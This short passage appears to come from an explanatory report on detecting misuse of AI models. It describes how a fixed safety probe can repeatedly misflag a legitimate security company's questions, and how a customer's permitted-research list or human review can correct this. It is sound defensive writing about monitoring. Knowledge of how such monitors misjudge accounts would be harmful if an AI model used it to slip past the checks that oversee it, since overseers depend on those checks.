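For some customers, though, the errors are correlated. A security company may ask the same kind of legitimate question all day, and a probe that misjudges one of those questions will probably misjudge many. The company's account could then collect more flags than a real attacker's. Anthropic's self-assessment can allow for this if its instruction lists the research a customer has permission to do. A fixed probe cannot use such a list, so the operator has to apply the exception after the probe produces its score, or have a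 person review the account before acting.
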